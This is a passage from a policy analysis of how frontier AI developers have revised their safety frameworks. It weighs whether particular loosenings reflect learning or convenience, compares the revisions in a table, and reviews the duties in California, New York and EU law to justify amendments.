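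An amendment's timing is some evidence that it was convenient, but not much. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80% of convenient amendments and 40% of well-founded ones come in the month before a release they affect. An amendment's arrival in that month then doubles the odds that it was convenient. An observer who had put the probability of convenience at 25% should raise it only to 40%.

Frequent releases weaken the evidence further. If a company releases a model every 60 days, an amendment on a random date has a 13% chance of falling in the eight days before a release and a 23% chance of falling in the two weeks before. Observers should therefore count only releases that the old rule would have delayed, prevented or made more expensive. Identifying them usually requires knowing what the company's tests had shown by then.

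A developer can avoid this suspicion by amending a rule long before it takes effect, but will then have little experience to cite. Anthropic has faced both criticisms, the first over the timing of its insider exclusion and the second over dropping its promise to pause without experience to support the change.

A developer can address doubts about an amendment's timing by finishing the pending release under the old rule and applying the new one from the next model onwards. It then gains nothing immediate from the amendment. If the old rule is harmful or impossible to follow, the developer could instead assess the pending model under both versions and publish both results. Readers would then learn whether the amendment had changed the decision, which is usually what disputes about timing concern.

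### What outsiders cannot see

The evidence that would settle most of these disputes is inside the companies, including drafts of amendments, the dates of test results, cost estimates, and internal objections. Some of it is sensitive. A description of the insider controls that failed an assessment could help a thief, but the number of test rounds a company completed in a year would not.

A claim that a developer makes without evidence is unsupported, though not necessarily false, and only the developer can supply the evidence. Observers who treat silence as proof of bad faith will sometimes misjudge an honest company with a poor communications team. But if they assume the most favourable explanation instead, every company has a reason to stay silent.

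Outside reviewers can check some of a company's reasons for an amendment without making everything public. A reviewer could examine a proposed amendment as METR examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The reviewer could confirm, for instance, that the company had found a control unworkable before knowing which model would need it, without describing the control.

Employees are another possible source. In March 2026, Anthropic published an expanded policy for reporting breaches of its framework, which also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. This helps detect broken rules but is less useful against a bad amendment, because a company that changes a rule by the proper procedure has not broken it.

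### The revisions compared

The table applies the seven questions to the main revisions. "Confidence" means how firmly the public evidence supports each verdict. A verdict that mentions convenience describes how the change looks on that evidence, not anyone's intentions.

| Revision | Rule applied? | Difficulty checkable? | No larger than needed? | Just before a constrained release? | Loosenings disclosed? | Checkable replacement? | Stricter rules too? | Verdict (confidence) |
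|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: testing | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | None evident | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Learning, but the remedy went further than the evidence (medium) |
| Anthropic, October 2024: triggers and safeguards | Mostly not | No | Doubtful | None evident | No | Partly | Yes | New view of the danger, not a lesson (high) |
| Anthropic, March 2025: defining the next level | No attempt reported | No | No | Recorded weeks before one | Late | Partly | Yes | Redesign, poorly disclosed (medium) |
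| Anthropic, May 2025: insiders | In preparation | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | No | Possibly convenient (low) |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Some | Change of priorities (medium) |
| OpenAI, April 2025: testing and audits | Doubtful | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Partly | Some | Probably convenient (medium) |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: test intervals | Briefly at most | No | No | Unclear | No | Later | Yes | No lesson shown (high) |
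| Google DeepMind, September 2025: security that matches rivals | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Later | Judgement about rivals (medium) |
| Anthropic, February 2026: the pause | Only at ASL-3 | Partly | No | Higher thresholds were close | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mainly a judgement about rivals (high) |
| Anthropic, April and July 2026: AI research threshold | Yes | Partly | Not in July | Possibly | Mostly | Partly | Some | Real difficulty, excessive remedy (medium) |
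| Anthropic, May 2026: novel weapons | Probably | Barely | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Possibly convenient (low) |
| OpenAI, August 2026: controls after the breach | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, but mostly stricter | No new framework yet | Partly | Yes | Learning (high) |

Adding up the cells would be a mistake, because the columns matter in different ways. A developer that never applied a rule cannot claim experience of applying it, however open it was about the change. Suspicious timing is only a reason to look more closely. Both low-confidence verdicts come from cases where the timing was suspicious and the deciding evidence is private.

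Observers can also be highly confident about what a company has shown without knowing its motive. Google DeepMind gave no reason for dropping its test intervals, so it is nearly certain that the company did not show that the change came from a lesson, although its staff may have learned one.

Only the OpenAI controls of August 2026 have an unqualified "yes" for a checkable difficulty, and they mostly made the rules stricter. The best-documented loosenings are all Anthropic's. Its candour also let critics calculate the effect of a six-month interval and compare two descriptions of the same edit. Comparisons that only count faults will penalise openness, because a company that publishes almost nothing is harder to catch in a contradiction. Entries marked "unclear" should therefore count against a developer too.

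### Ratings and comparative studies

Most evaluations of safety frameworks grade a company or a text at one moment, including SaferAI's ratings, the study by Stelling and colleagues, and Coggins and colleagues' analysis of OpenAI's framework. In the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices. The framework is only one part of that grade, so a company that loosens its framework could still get a higher grade by improving something else.

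METR's December 2025 comparison is closer to a measurement over time, because it updates a report from August 2024. METR checked whether each framework contains nine elements and quoted the relevant passages:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployment | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A policy on updates | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
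| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 |

METR concluded that many of the elements it had found in 2024 were still present. Its report, which METR says is descriptive and not a set of recommendations, is useful for learning what the industry has in common. But counting elements misses most loosenings. For example, Google DeepMind's framework counts as covering the timing of tests whether the company specifies a sixfold increase in computation or only promises to test "regularly".

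The count also depends on how generously the reader interprets each framework. METR lists Google DeepMind among the developers with conditions for halting both deployment and development, although version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework only implies a duty to stop. METR also lists cyber operations among the threats that Anthropic's version 2.2 covers, although that version set no threshold for them.

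Industry-wide figures can change even if no company amends its framework. All three frameworks in METR's 2024 report had capability thresholds. By December 2025 METR had added nine more frameworks, and the share with thresholds had fallen to 75%, although the original three all still had theirs.

These methods produce very different but compatible findings because each assesses something different. METR checked whether frameworks address a subject, and found accountability provisions in all twelve. SaferAI rated the quality of risk management and gave every developer a low score. Coggins and colleagues examined what the text requires and concluded that OpenAI's framework guarantees no mitigation. A company that removed a firm duty could therefore keep its place in METR's table, lose points from SaferAI, and get the same assessment from researchers who thought the duty was never binding.

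To measure loosening directly, researchers would have to score the old and new versions of a framework against the same criteria. They could hide the version numbers from the scorers and publish the result for each criterion.

METR's comparison reveals more about how companies amend their frameworks. Magic ties loosening to evidence most clearly. It may raise its benchmark threshold if public evidence emerges that more capable models can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk, and the board must approve the change with input from outside advisers. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, plans a yearly external review of its framework. Microsoft promises a discussion every six months and acknowledges that better science may add requirements or make old ones unnecessary.

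Version 2 of OpenAI's framework specifies only who reviews a proposed change and how often the company will revisit the text. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework goes slightly further, because its reviews cover whether the company has followed the framework. Neither requires the company to publish evidence before relaxing a rule.

### Legal duties to explain a change

Legislators have begun to require explanations that developers used to give voluntarily. The duties in California, New York and the European Union differ in what sets them off and in who gets to read the result:

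| | California, Senate Bill 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Change covered | Material modification | Material modification | Any update |
| Explanation | A justification | A justification | A changelog of how and why, with version number and date |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Changelog included with the update; regulator gets access within five business days |
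| Reader | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Maximum penalty or other sanction | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Information requests, access to models or recalls |

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies this duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material modification, they must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

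The law does not define a material modification to a framework, so a developer has some room to decide that a change is too small to need explaining. For example, Anthropic edited its AI research threshold in April 2026 and was inconsistent about how important the change was.

The law also sets no standard for the justification. It does not require evidence, a description of alternatives or a list of every change. The deadline allows a developer to amend a rule on 1 June, release a model under the new text on 9 June and explain the change on 1 July. Anthropic's version 2.2 was stricter about timing, since the company promised to publish amendments before they took effect.

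The duty to justify amendments has some force because a large developer may not make a materially false statement about how it has implemented its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that justified an amendment by claiming that a two-week trial had taken ten weeks could break this rule, but a claim that the trial was burdensome would be hard to disprove. The law may therefore encourage vague explanations, at least until someone challenges one.

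A developer may redact a justification to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Investigators could therefore examine the evidence later, even if the public never sees it.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its wording on amendments is almost identical to California's, but it requires a developer to describe its practices "in detail". The attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer fails to publish a required document or comply with its own framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the rewrite cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual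 revenue for the smallest company the law covers, so publicity may deter companies more than the fine.

New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the Act, including further publication requirements. The office could use this power to ask for redlines or a minimum standard of evidence. Neither New York's law nor California's is certain to survive in its present form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned that both laws could be prime targets.

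The European Code is stricter about content. A developer that signs the Code must record "how and why the Framework has been updated" for every update. It must also justify the points at which it tests its models, so a framework that promised only to test "regularly" would probably fall short. The updated framework must be at least state-of-the-art, and neither state law limits loosening in this way.

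At least once a year, a signatory must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, including the reasons for any failure. This assessment would show whether the company had applied a rule before dropping it. Signatories must give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework and its updates within five business days, but that provision does not mention the assessment. The public may see even less, because signatories must publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

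Developers may also decline to sign the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

These rules still allow fixed numbers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text that draws on the European Code and Senate Bill 53, has a hypothetical developer test at every doubling of effective compute. OpenAI had removed the same trigger seven months before the draft appeared in November. The draft leaves a space for the developer to justify its choice, and METR does not present the text as its recommendation.

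Anthropic's notes on its 2026 amendments suggest how brief a published reason can be. For version 3.3, its updates page lists three changes but explains only the new weapons threshold, in a single clause. Anthropic does not present that note as a legal justification, and its changelog has more detail. But a company that copied the note into a legal document would have met California's deadline, and the text of the law gives little basis for calling the note inadequate.

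### When the legal framework is a separate document

These duties apply to whichever document a developer uses to comply with the law, which may not be its best-known framework. METR noted in its comparison that companies may keep separate compliance documents. OpenAI, for example, designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law and as the public summary of the framework it maintains for the European Code. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

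OpenAI set out a fuller procedure for amending the legal document than it has for the voluntary one:

- The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, senior security, compliance and legal officers, or the company's executives may propose an update.
- The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required.
- OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary.
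- It publishes the changes and their justifications in a changelog within 30 days.

The company also reviews the document at least every 12 months. If it finds it has not followed the document, it must write a plan to correct this for the purposes of the European Code.

This procedure restores part of what OpenAI dropped in April 2025, when it stopped requiring a summary of the evidence for and against each change to the Preparedness Framework. The new justifications are public, unlike the old summaries, but they don't have to include the evidence against a change, and the procedure covers only the legal document.

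OpenAI could therefore remove another risk category from the Preparedness Framework without having to justify the change publicly under the procedure it wrote for its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. The two documents are not fully separate, because the Frontier Governance Framework refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on releases. If OpenAI rewrote that appendix, it might be making a material change to its legal framework without editing the framework itself. Neither California's definitions nor OpenAI's procedure addresses this case.

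OpenAI has good reasons to keep two documents. A company may hesitate to promise more than the law requires if every extra promise exposes it to penalties, and OpenAI can use its own definitions and thresholds in the voluntary one. But the company already has staff and a procedure for publishing changelogs with justifications. Extending that procedure to the Preparedness Framework would take little extra work, and the rewrite it announced in August 2026 would be an obvious place to start.
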